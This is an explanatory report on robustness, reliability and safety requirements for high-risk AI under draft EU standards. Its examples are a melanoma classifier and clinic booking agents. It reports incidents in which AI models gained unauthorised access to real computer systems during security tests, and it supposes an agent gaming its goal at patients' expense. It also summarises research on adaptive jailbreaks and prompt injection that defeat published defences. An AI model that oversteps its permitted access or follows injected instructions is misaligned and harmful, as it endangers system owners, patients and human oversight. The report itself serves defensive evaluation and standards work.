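Only the first duty is about keeping attackers out. The other four assume that some will get in, which is a sensible assumption given how defences have performed. (How a service keeps running after a successful attack is a matter for fallback plans.)

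The provider must then test the measures. The draft has separate clauses on poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality and the exploitation of models, and on *red-teaming*, in which people act as attackers. Other clauses cover acceptance criteria, the events in a system's life that call for new tests, and what the provider should assume the attacker knows.

The result of a robustness test can depend on how much access the attacker is assumed to have. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) distinguishes three levels: the attacker knows everything about the model, sees only its answers and the scores behind them, or sees only the answers. A company that tests at the lowest level is relying on its model staying secret. Security engineers usually assume that attackers know the design, because secrets leak and models can be copied.

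CEN-CENELEC promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate, but it also gives providers considerable freedom. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify the choice in the technical file. The draft states that "it is not possible to eliminate all cybersecurity risks" and that it does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

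CEN-CENELEC should review the note to the definition of cybersecurity risk before it finishes the text. The note, based on a general information-security standard, describes harm "to an organization". If an attacker makes the system miss a melanoma, however, the main victim is the patient. The phrase is probably carried over from that standard, since the draft's introduction mentions health, safety and fundamental rights, but a provider that followed the note literally would protect the organization instead of the patient.

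### A mathematical guarantee

To defend against adversarial examples, a provider can sometimes prove that no alteration of an input up to a certain size will change the model's answer. The best-known method for large models is *randomised smoothing*, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put in its standard form in 2019.

The system makes many copies of a photograph and adds random noise to every colour value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The model classifies all the copies, and the system gives the most common answer. If p is the probability that the model gives this answer on a noisy copy, and p is above one half, then no alteration smaller than the *certified radius* R can change the system's answer:

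R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

The formula works because noise makes similar photographs harder to tell apart. If an attacker alters the photograph by a distance d, the noisy copies of the altered version largely overlap with those of the original. Cohen and colleagues proved that, for any model, the probability of the original answer cannot fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). At d = 0.4, this lower limit is about 0.68, so the original answer still has a majority. At d = 0.64, the limit reaches 0.5 and a majority is no longer guaranteed.

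The system has to estimate p from a sample. If the model classifies 900 of 1,000 noisy copies as melanoma, the 95% lower confidence limit for p is about 0.88, and the radius shrinks to just under 0.6. The proof then holds with 95% confidence instead of certainty, and checking one mole takes 1,000 runs of the model.

A radius of 0.64 also covers only small changes to an image. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A small photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 such values. Within this radius, an attacker could change 41 of them by 0.1 each, or all of them by less than half of one of the 255 steps on a normal screen. A slight turn of the camera changes the values by far more, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

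The certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable. If the system wrongly calls a melanoma benign in nine noisy copies out of ten, the formula certifies that answer with the same radius it would give a correct one. Nor does the certificate protect against someone who steals the model or poisons it before smoothing. A provider should therefore report the share of melanomas that the system both detects and certifies at a given radius, and explain why it chose that radius.

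### When attackers adapt to the defence

Most defences have not been proven to work, so their developers rely on tests. A common test for a language model uses a fixed collection of attacks that worked on earlier models. But *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that these prompts never change in response to the defence, while a real attacker can read each reply and revise the next attempt.

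A defence can look much stronger in its developers' tests than it does against attacks adapted to it. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that they weren't exploiting errors in the scoring.

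Two of the defences are meant to make the user's real task clearer to the model. The fixed attacks in a standard benchmark succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an automated adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. A competition with over 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks on one and 178 on the other. Two adaptive methods succeeded against a third defence, designed to prevent jailbreaks, in 96% and 98% of cases.

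These results also show why a confidence interval doesn't measure resilience to future attacks. If 100 attacks from a fixed collection all fail, the usual formula puts the true success rate below about 3%. That bound would hold if future attackers picked at random from the same collection, but they have a strong incentive to use attacks outside it.

Some defences considerably reduce the success rate of attacks. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports on a model trained to resist a second model that was trained to attack it. Four automated attacks succeeded between 45% and 62% of the time on the original model, and between 7% and 25% after the training. The average fell from 53% to 13%, but an attacker would use the method that still works 25% of the time.

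Even 25% may be too optimistic. The paper calls its attacks adaptive because they respond to the model's behaviour, but Nasr and colleagues cite two of the same methods as examples of generic attacks that researchers run with small budgets and don't tailor to the defence. By their stricter standard, the figures show that the training helps against known methods, but not how well it would work against an attacker who had studied the defence.

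The pessimistic evidence also has limits. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence in isolation, and several layers together might do better. They also gave the attackers ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. A provider could fairly reply that few people would use days of computing time to fool a mole checker. But this argument weakens if one person can find an attack and share it with thousands of others, who then need no skill or computing power of their own.

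The results are a strong reason not to rely on the model alone to keep an agent secure. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that an instruction such as "do not delete files" is not a security control, because an attacker may get the model to ignore it. The surrounding software should instead withhold the ability to delete files. Similarly, an agent that summarises a doctor's email needs permission to read messages, but if the software gives it no way to send or delete them, a successful injection can't make it do so.

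This approach limits the damage even when an attack gets past the defences. However, an attacker can still misuse the permissions that the agent needs for its job. The hijacked email agent could leave an urgent biopsy result out of its summary without breaking any access rule. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a survey that found no current defence able to prevent this kind of misuse. The paper expects prEN 18282 to cover permission management. ISO/IEC 27090, the international document on the same threats, offers guidance but no testable requirements.

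### The price in accuracy

A defence can also make a system worse at its normal work. With randomised smoothing, more noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also hides details that the model needs. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, ordinary accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0.

Some researchers think such a loss is unavoidable. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues made the argument precise in 2019 with a simple imagined task. A system receives one strong cue, which is right 95% of the time, and many faint ones. Each faint cue is almost useless alone, but together they are nearly always right. An attacker's small changes can reverse all the faint cues but not the strong one.

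A system that uses only the strong cue is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. To be right 99% of the time, it has to follow the faint cues in at least four-fifths of the cases where the strong cue misleads. An attacker who reverses the faint cues in an ordinary case makes it look exactly like one of those misleading cases, so the system usually follows the faint cues to the wrong answer. Its accuracy under attack is at most 19%. In general, if the strong cue is right with probability q and the system's normal error rate is δ, accuracy under attack cannot exceed δ × q/(1 − q).

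Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) trained one network normally on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and another on versions of those photographs altered to mislead it, a method called *adversarial training*. The normally trained network classified 95.2% of images correctly when they were unaltered and 3.5% under attack. The adversarially trained network scored 87.3% and 45.8%, so its accuracy was about eight percentage points lower on unaltered images and 42 points higher under attack.

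Nolte and colleagues note that research is divided on whether the trade-off is inherent. The main objection is that the imagined task may not resemble real ones. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between images of different classes in several collections. In CIFAR-10, any two images from different classes differed by at least 0.21 in some colour value, while the usual attack changes each value by no more than about 0.03. A perfect classifier could therefore tell the classes apart even after an attack. On this view, the loss comes from training methods that fail to find such a classifier, and it should shrink as those methods improve.

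The loss of ordinary accuracy that comes with training a model to resist attacks has shrunk. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), using far more training data and computing power, reached about 94% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 74% under attacks of the same size. This is strong evidence that improving accuracy under attack doesn't require giving up a fixed amount of accuracy on unaltered images. The remaining loss may not disappear, though, and melanomas may be harder to classify than CIFAR-10 images because some look so much like benign moles that doctors disagree about the photograph.

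A provider has to choose with the methods that exist now. Suppose an undefended skin-cancer system has a recall of 0.92 on normal photographs and 0.10 on attacked ones, while a defended version has 0.88 and 0.75. If attackers alter a share s of the melanoma photographs, the overall figures are:

- undefended: 0.92 − 0.82s
- defended: 0.88 − 0.13s

The undefended system finds more melanomas than the defended one as long as s, the share of scans that are attacked, is below about 6%. This is very likely in an ordinary clinic, where patients want a correct diagnosis. The share could rise above 6% if life insurers started to demand a clean scan, which would give applicants a reason to cheat. It also depends partly on which system is chosen, since people are more likely to attack a system once they have heard that it is easy to fool.

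### What "resilient" can mean

Article 15 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to faults and errors, but "resilient" to attacks, without that qualifier. On a literal reading, the duty on attacks is stricter, and a single successful attack would put the provider in breach.

Nolte and colleagues argue that the law cannot require full resistance to attack, because some risk remains after every protective measure. The rest of the article supports this view, since paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity and paragraph 5 itself requires technical solutions that suit the circumstances and the risks. Read literally, the law would also ban every high-risk system built on a neural network, which can hardly have been the purpose of a law that sets conditions for selling such systems.

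Under the lenient reading, that no system can resist everything, a provider can describe any weakness as unavoidable, including one that a competent team would have fixed in a week. The word "resilient" is meaningful only if the provider says in advance which attackers the system should withstand and how much attack success is tolerable. The compliance checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) covers this with questions about which indicators the provider used for cybersecurity, which thresholds count as appropriate, and how the security measures affect the other legal requirements, but it leaves the figures to the provider.

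For the skin-cancer system, an answer might look like this, again with invented figures:

> The system shall reclassify no more than 5% of detected melanomas as "benign" when testers alter the photographs in ways a dermatologist would not notice. The testers shall see only the system's answers and may submit up to 1,000 versions of each photograph. They shall know how the defences work and have four weeks to adapt their attacks. Recall on unaltered photographs shall remain at least 90%. The provider shall repeat the test after every update of the model and at least once a year.

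The defended system above would fail this requirement on two counts. Its recall on normal photographs is 88%, and attackers turn about 15% of its detections into misses (0.13 out of 0.88). The company would have to improve the system or openly justify weaker figures to an assessor.

Such a requirement still depends on who carries out the test. A company that hires mediocre attackers will get a better result than one that hires good ones, which gives companies an incentive to hire worse testers. The yearly repetition matters because attacks can improve even if the model in the clinic stays the same. If someone publishes a better attack in the spring, a system that passed in January can fail the same test by summer.

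## Reliability and reproducibility

An AI system can also fail when no one is attacking it and its equipment hasn't changed. Reliability is how consistently the system works properly across repeated runs and the range of situations its provider designed it for. An average success rate is a poor guide to reliability because it doesn't show which attempts fail.

### Two ways to fail one time in ten

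Suppose a skin clinic is choosing between two AI agents that book biopsies, each with a 90% success rate. The first has a 10% chance of failing on every booking. The second always fails for the 10% of patients who need an interpreter and books everyone else correctly.

The first agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt, so if the clinic gives it the same booking eight times, the chance that it succeeds every time is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The second agent will succeed on all eight attempts for 90% of patients and fail on all eight for the other 10%.

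The second agent is easier to use safely. Once the clinic notices the pattern, a receptionist can handle the bookings that need an interpreter, and the agent will make no more mistakes. To get the same result from the first agent, staff would have to check every booking. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) similarly argues that when models have equal accuracy, developers can debug a fixed set of failures and build safeguards around it.

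This advantage disappears if nobody can find the pattern, for example because the patients in the failing tenth have nothing obvious in common. The second agent may then be the worse choice, since the same patients bear all its failures and retrying doesn't help them. Retrying does help with the first agent's random failures, since two attempts both fail only 1% of the time if the failures are independent. But someone has to notice the first failure, and it must not have done any damage, such as cancelling another patient's biopsy.

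### Counting runs that all succeed

*τ-bench* (2024), a test of agents in simulated customer service, introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out the attempt that worked, but an agent handling a customer's refund request usually gets only one attempt.

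To estimate both measures, testers run each task n times and count the successes, c:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If an agent succeeds in 4 of 5 runs and k is 2, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. Squaring the success rate of 0.8 would give 0.64, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average. The estimate of pass@2 is 1, because no pair contains two failures.

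Comparing pass^k with the ordinary success rate, p, helps show whether an agent's failures are spread across tasks or concentrated in some of them. If every task has the same chance of success, pass^k equals p to the power k, its lowest possible value for a given p. If the agent always fails the same tasks and always completes the others, pass^k equals p. Pass^8 is 43% for the first booking agent and 90% for the second.

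The gap between single-run and repeated-run success was already large in 2024. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites a result from that year in which GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single run but only 25% in every one of eight runs. If each task had had the same independent 61% chance of success on every run, the second figure would have been about 2%, so many of the failures must have been concentrated in particular tasks.

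*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Each model attempted each task 20 times, and a program checked after each attempt whether the databases contained the right changes and no others. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of tasks on all 20 attempts. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, scored 57.4% and 17.6%. The gap between the two models was about nine percentage points on individual attempts and about 30 points when every attempt had to succeed.

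A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% all 20 times. On 78% of the tasks, it succeeded on only some attempts, so a buyer who saw it complete one of those tasks in a demonstration would learn little about the next attempt. Li and colleagues also found that many failed attempts ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to a database, so a clinic can't treat the absence of an error message as a sign of success.

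Models are inconsistent even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, but they answered every variant correctly in every run for between 80.5% and 92.4% of groups. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) identifies the top scorer as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

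These figures probably overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues started each group from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The errors were also concentrated in one area, with 73% of wrong answers involving visual perception.

### Has reliability kept pace with capability?

Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released over 24 months, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the latest. Running as agents, the models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which involves web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They did each task five times under the same conditions. They also did the tasks with reworded instructions, changed data formats and deliberate tool failures. After each task, they rated their own confidence.

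The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the quality of those confidence ratings. Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, while the reliability score rose only slightly. The reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where tasks are more open-ended. Stated confidence became noticeably better calibrated in recent models, but whether an agent succeeded still varied a lot between runs. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task, which adds variation.

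Part of this result comes from how they define consistency. If p is the share of runs in which an agent completes a task, its consistency on that task is:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds five times out of five has a consistency score of 1, and so does one that fails all five times, because the measure is meant to be independent of accuracy. An agent that succeeds four times scores 0.36. Suppose an old agent always fails a task and its successor succeeds 80% of the time. Consistency falls from 1 to 0.36, although the chance of five successes in a row rises from zero to 33%. Low consistency in a new model therefore doesn't mean that it fails more often than the old one.

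Rabanser and colleagues defend measuring reliability separately from capability because current agents are far from perfect. In reply to the objection that a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable, they accept only that an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent. Results from ShellBench, a newer benchmark of 100 everyday tasks with realistic emails, spreadsheets and receipts, support their view of current agents. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, reports that even agents built on leading models fail to complete four in ten of these tasks on average.

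Whether reliability has kept pace with capability depends on what the user needs. Rising accuracy has helped users who care only about how many attempts fail, but users who need to know in advance which attempts will fail have gained much less, at least on GAIA, where recent models were no better than earlier ones at distinguishing their successes from their failures. The evidence for this slower progress is limited because Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, one with just 26 tasks, and one agent design for each.

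### Showing that failures are rare

Suppose the clinic wants evidence that an agent gets fewer than one booking in 1,000 wrong. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the provider can claim with 95% confidence that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 bookings. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the provider needs about 4,700 trials to make the same claim.

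To have a 95% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, an agent must fail no more than about once in 58,000 bookings, which is far better than the claim. This gives the provider of a weaker agent a reason to keep testing until it gets a clean batch. If an agent's failure rate is exactly one in 1,000 bookings, about 5% of its batches of 3,000 will be clean, so 20 batches give it about a 64% chance of at least one clean result. A provider should therefore report every batch, including those with failures.

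The 3/n rule assumes that trials are independent, but repeated runs of the same task often aren't. A provider could reach 3,000 trials by giving the agent 100 different bookings 30 times each. If the agent always fails on 1% of bookings, there is a 37% chance that none of those are among the 100 and all 3,000 runs succeed. The provider would then claim a failure rate ten times lower than the true one. Trials can also affect each other if one attempt leaves a booking in the database and the next finds the work already done. Li and colleagues prevented this by resetting the databases before every attempt.

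The test cases must also resemble those the agent handles in use. Suppose one patient in 10,000 shares a name and a date of birth with another patient, and the agent always books the wrong one. A random sample of 3,000 bookings has a 74% chance of including no such patient. The claim of less than one failure in 1,000 would still be true, but every patient in this situation would lose an appointment. Testers can add such cases deliberately, as long as they report them separately from the random sample.

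Rabanser and colleagues point out that traditional reliability engineering assumes a known mix of demands on the system, but an agent may meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance. The assumption is more realistic for a booking agent that works with one clinic's forms than for an agent with access to the whole internet.

In 1993, long before current AI, Ricky Butler and George Finelli at NASA, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, argued that testing alone could not show the very low failure rates wanted for aircraft software. Aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

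Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a system has run for some period without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Stronger claims need other evidence, such as an analysis of the design. That evidence is harder to get for neural networks because the available proofs mostly cover small changes to individual inputs.

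### What 61 successes in 100 can establish

A success rate alone can leave out considerable uncertainty. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models controlling a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks, with ten scored episodes per task. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of the 100 episodes. If the episodes were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would be about 51% to 71%.

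That interval applies only to this mix of tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time on four of them: walking to a goal without moving any packages, playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor. These account for 40 of its 61 successes. No model got a single item of laundry into the washing machine, so the 61% average is a poor guide to performance on that task. On the other five tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 21 of 50 episodes, or 42%.

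Ten successes out of ten are also weaker evidence than they look. Even if the trials were independent, that result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. They were not fully independent, because the model first practised each task five times, and each of the ten scored episodes started from a copy of the notes and code it had kept. One good set of notes could explain all ten successes on the piano, and the model might write worse notes after another practice session.

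Each scored episode also used a new scene, with a different room, lighting and layout, so readers can't tell from the results whether GPT-6.2 Astra would fail again in the same scenes or its failures vary from run to run. To find out, Artificial Analysis would have to run each scene several times and repeat the practice sessions.

The test shows that the model can do some of these tasks repeatedly in unfamiliar simulated rooms. It also gives some support for ranking GPT-6.2 Astra above Claude Fable 5.2, which succeeded in 43 episodes. The difference between Fable and GPT-6.2 Sol, which succeeded in 41, could easily be due to chance.

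### Repeating a test

Reproducibility is narrower than reliability. A system is reproducible if the same test under the same conditions gives the same result. Without reproducibility, an outsider can't confirm a provider's figures, and an engineer may be unable to recreate a failure to study it.

The first step is to record the conditions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists the minimum to record for each attempt by an agent, including the task, the software versions, the budget and how the attempt ended. The record also includes the agent's configuration: its model, instructions, tools and memory, the program that checks its work, its rules for recovering from errors, and the point at which a person takes over. A provider that records only the model's name omits most of the information that could explain a different result.

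The expert group's 2019 guidelines also suggest *replication files*, which let others repeat each step of a system's development, from data collection to results. For the skin-cancer company, these would include the photographs and their labels, the split into training and test sets, and the code for training and scoring.

Open files also help others find mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24, such as wrong answer keys. An agent that correctly handled a task with a wrong answer key every time would have been scored as failing every time. Readers also found a mistake in the consistency formula in an earlier version of Rabanser and colleagues' paper.

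Even with complete records, a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The model calculates a probability for each possible next *token*, a word or part of a word, and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, but in practice its text often still varies between runs.

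Rounding is one reason a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4. Adding from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 twice and gets 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions inside the model. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output depends on that choice.

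In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked an open-weight model the same question 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. They then rewrote the calculations so that the batch of requests processed together no longer affected the order of the additions. After this change, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly. A buyer who uses a model through a supplier's server usually can't make this change.

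A provider can also make a test too reproducible. A program's random choices come from a starting number called a *seed*, and reusing the seed repeats the choices. If the provider tests the booking agent with one seed but clinics use it with a new seed every time, the test won't show the variation that patients will experience. The provider should record the seeds so that others can repeat the test, and use many seeds to measure reliability.

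### When a supplier changes the model

Many providers build their systems on a language model that another company runs. If the provider of the booking agent has collected 3,000 clean trials and the supplier then replaces the model, the new system strictly speaking has no trials, so the 3/n rule gives no bound on its failure rate.

An update can cause harm even if the average success rate improves. An agent that consistently fails on the same tasks is easier to use safely, but only while those tasks stay the same. For example, a receptionist may take all bookings that need an interpreter because the old model got them wrong. The new model may handle these correctly but start to fail when parents book for their children. The receptionist would then keep taking the interpreter bookings unnecessarily, while nobody checked the children's bookings.

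The provider can reduce this risk by paying for a fixed version of the model and requiring notice before the supplier withdraws it. While the old and new versions are both available, the provider can run them on the same cases. This saves a lot of work when the outputs are short. If the skin-cancer system answers only "melanoma" or "benign", the provider already knows which of the old answers were right, so it can concentrate on the photographs where the answer changed. If the system wrote letters to patients, almost every letter would need a new check, because the wording would differ even where the content was the same.

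The provider should also test the new version on fresh cases, since the developers may have spent months adjusting the system to the old ones. Real use alone may not supply enough fresh cases. A clinic with 500 bookings a month takes six months to reach 3,000, so if the supplier updates the model every three months, no version will handle that many. The provider would then have to combine bookings from several clinics or use simulated ones.

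Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating reliability tests at regular intervals, because the databases, tools and documents around an agent also change. Some test results can remain valid after a model update if they concern parts of the system that stayed the same. For example, if separate software prevents double-booked patient appointments whatever the model requests, the provider's earlier tests of that software still count. A provider that relies more on such fixed limits and less on the model's own behaviour therefore has less to retest.

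## Safety and acceptable risk

Safety concerns the harm that comes from using a system. Tests of accuracy, robustness and reliability measure performance, so a system can do well on all of them and still hurt people. The expert group put robustness and safety into one requirement, but a provider has to demonstrate each one separately because a system can have either without the other.

### Safe but useless, robust but harmful

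A safety requirement only makes sense together with a minimum level of performance. A driverless car that never leaves the garage will never run anyone over, but it is also useless. Doing nothing is safe only if nobody depends on the system. An ambulance that never moves, for example, endangers the patients waiting for it.

The opposite case is a system that pursues a badly chosen goal perfectly consistently. Suppose a clinic tells a booking agent to shorten the waiting list, and the agent offers only 5 a.m. appointments so that patients give up and leave the list. It may do this in every run, however the clinic words the instruction, and even when someone tries to interfere. The agent is then accurate, robust and reliable when measured against the clinic's goal.

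Making a model more reliable at its task would not make it safer if it is willing to take harmful actions to complete that task. In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models were deliberately running without their usual cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured test environment had let them reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, but also to the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

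An inaccurate system can be harmless. A program that writes mathematical proofs may be wrong nine times in ten without hurting anyone if a proof checker rejects every invalid proof. A doctor who checks letters drafted by a language model is a weaker safeguard, since someone who has read 40 correct letters in a row may only skim the next one. Safety then depends on how many errors the doctor catches, so the provider has to test the doctor's checking as well as the model.

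### Risk and residual risk

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft European standard prEN 18228, gives risk two components, the probability of harm and its severity. Multiplying them is convenient but can hide the difference between likely small accidents and unlikely large ones. A one-in-ten chance of one death and a one-in-1,000 chance of 100 deaths both come to 0.1 expected deaths, but many regulators set stricter limits for accidents that kill many people at once.

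*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all protective measures. Suppose 20 in every 10,000 moles are melanomas and the skin-cancer system misses 8% of them, or 1.6. The clinic has a doctor recheck every mole the system clears. If the doctor catches half of the missed melanomas, 0.8 remain. But the system probably misses the melanomas that look most like ordinary moles, which doctors also tend to miss. If the doctor catches only one in five, about 1.3 remain. A provider that multiplies the two miss rates as if they were independent will underestimate the residual risk.

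Protective measures can create new risks. For example, a second look at screening results will lead to biopsies for some healthy people, so the provider has to include that harm in the total risk.

### How engineers set a target

Engineers normally begin with a *hazard analysis*, a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. For a robot arm in a factory, the hazard is the moving arm. In one scenario, a worker climbs over the fence to fetch a dropped part and comes within the arm's reach, and the harm is a crushed hand.

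The next step is to estimate how much protection is needed. Suppose someone climbs the fence once every two years and, without protection, would be seriously injured one time in five. That is 0.1 serious injuries a year. If the company accepts no more than one serious injury in 2,000 years, or 0.0005 a year, a device that stops the arm may fail at most once in every 200 times it has to act (0.0005 / 0.1).

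*Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on a safety device working correctly. The general standard for it, IEC 61508, sorts the permitted failure rates into four safety integrity levels (SIL). The levels limit the probability of failure per use for functions that have to act no more than once a year, and the failure rate per hour for those that have to act more often or continuously.

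| Level | Dangerous failures per use | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The robot's stopping device falls in Safety Integrity Level (SIL) 2. By the 3/n rule, 600 trials without a failure would support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the device fails at most once in 200 uses. At the strict end of the table, as with aircraft software, testing alone can't show that a system meets the required failure rate.

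Engineers combine test results with other evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. The main claim might be that a robot is safe enough for a particular factory. Narrower claims support it, such as that the analysis found all the serious hazards and that the stopping device meets SIL 2. Each claim has its own evidence and assumptions, so an outsider can challenge a particular step. This matters because small doubts about individual claims can add up to a large doubt about the main one. If the main claim depends on five independent claims, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only about 59%.

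A safety case can also merely confirm what everybody already believes. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and had missed the danger that destroyed it.

### Why learned components fit badly

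IEC 61508 distinguishes random hardware failures from design mistakes. Engineers can measure the rate at which relays wear out and fail. Software doesn't wear out, so the standard instead prescribes how to develop it. Developers must write down what the program has to do, derive the code from that specification, then review and test each part. The requirements get stricter with each higher safety integrity level.

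Nobody can specify in pixels what a worker looks like. If a robot recognises people with a neural network, the training photographs replace the specification, and an inspector can't trace a line of code back to a requirement. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469 that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged, addresses this problem and lists others: engineers can't isolate one behaviour of a network from the rest, tests cover only a small part of the possible inputs, and conditions change over time. Adding training data can make a model worse at handling rare but critical cases if the data consists mostly of common ones. A system that keeps learning also moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

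TR 5469 sorts AI technology by how well existing safety standards can handle it, and uses of AI by how directly they affect safety. A neural network that decides when to stop a robot arm needs far more evidence of safety than one that only helps engineers design the stopping device. Where existing standards don't fit, TR 5469 divides the work into collecting data, deriving a model from it and producing outputs, and developers set acceptance criteria for each stage.

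It also covers a simpler approach: leaving the AI out of the safety function. A light curtain, a row of beams that cuts the power when something interrupts them, can protect workers from a robot arm controlled by a neural network. Engineers can assess the light curtain with the usual methods, whatever the network does. This works well when unsafe conditions are easy to describe, such as a hand in the wrong place. It doesn't help the skin-cancer company, because no simple sensor can detect when the system has missed a melanoma.

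TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers information but sets no requirements. Its successor, the technical specification TS 22440, will have three parts. The first sets requirements, and ISO/IEC registered it as a project in May 2024. The second gives guidance, and the *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body, again includes conventional safety functions around AI systems. The third gives examples, and ISO/IEC closed voting and comments on a committee draft on 11 April 2026. TR 5469 remains in force in the meantime.

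### What prEN 18228 asks of a provider

The draft European standard on risk management applies product safety methods to all high-risk AI, including systems that pose no direct physical danger. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Damage to property or the environment counts only when it can affect people. The draft also excludes risks to organisations, which avoids the error in the cybersecurity draft's definition of risk.

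Under CEN-CENELEC's draft, the provider sets criteria for acceptable risk, searches for hazards in the intended purpose and in reasonably foreseeable misuse, and estimates and evaluates the risks. It then applies protective measures, checks that they work, and judges both the residual risk of each hazard and the total residual risk. It keeps collecting information after the sale and returns to earlier steps if necessary.

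A system's total risk needs to be judged separately from its individual risks, because many small risks can add up. If a system has 40 hazards, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of seriously harming a patient, each may look acceptable on its own, but together they seriously harm about one patient in 25.

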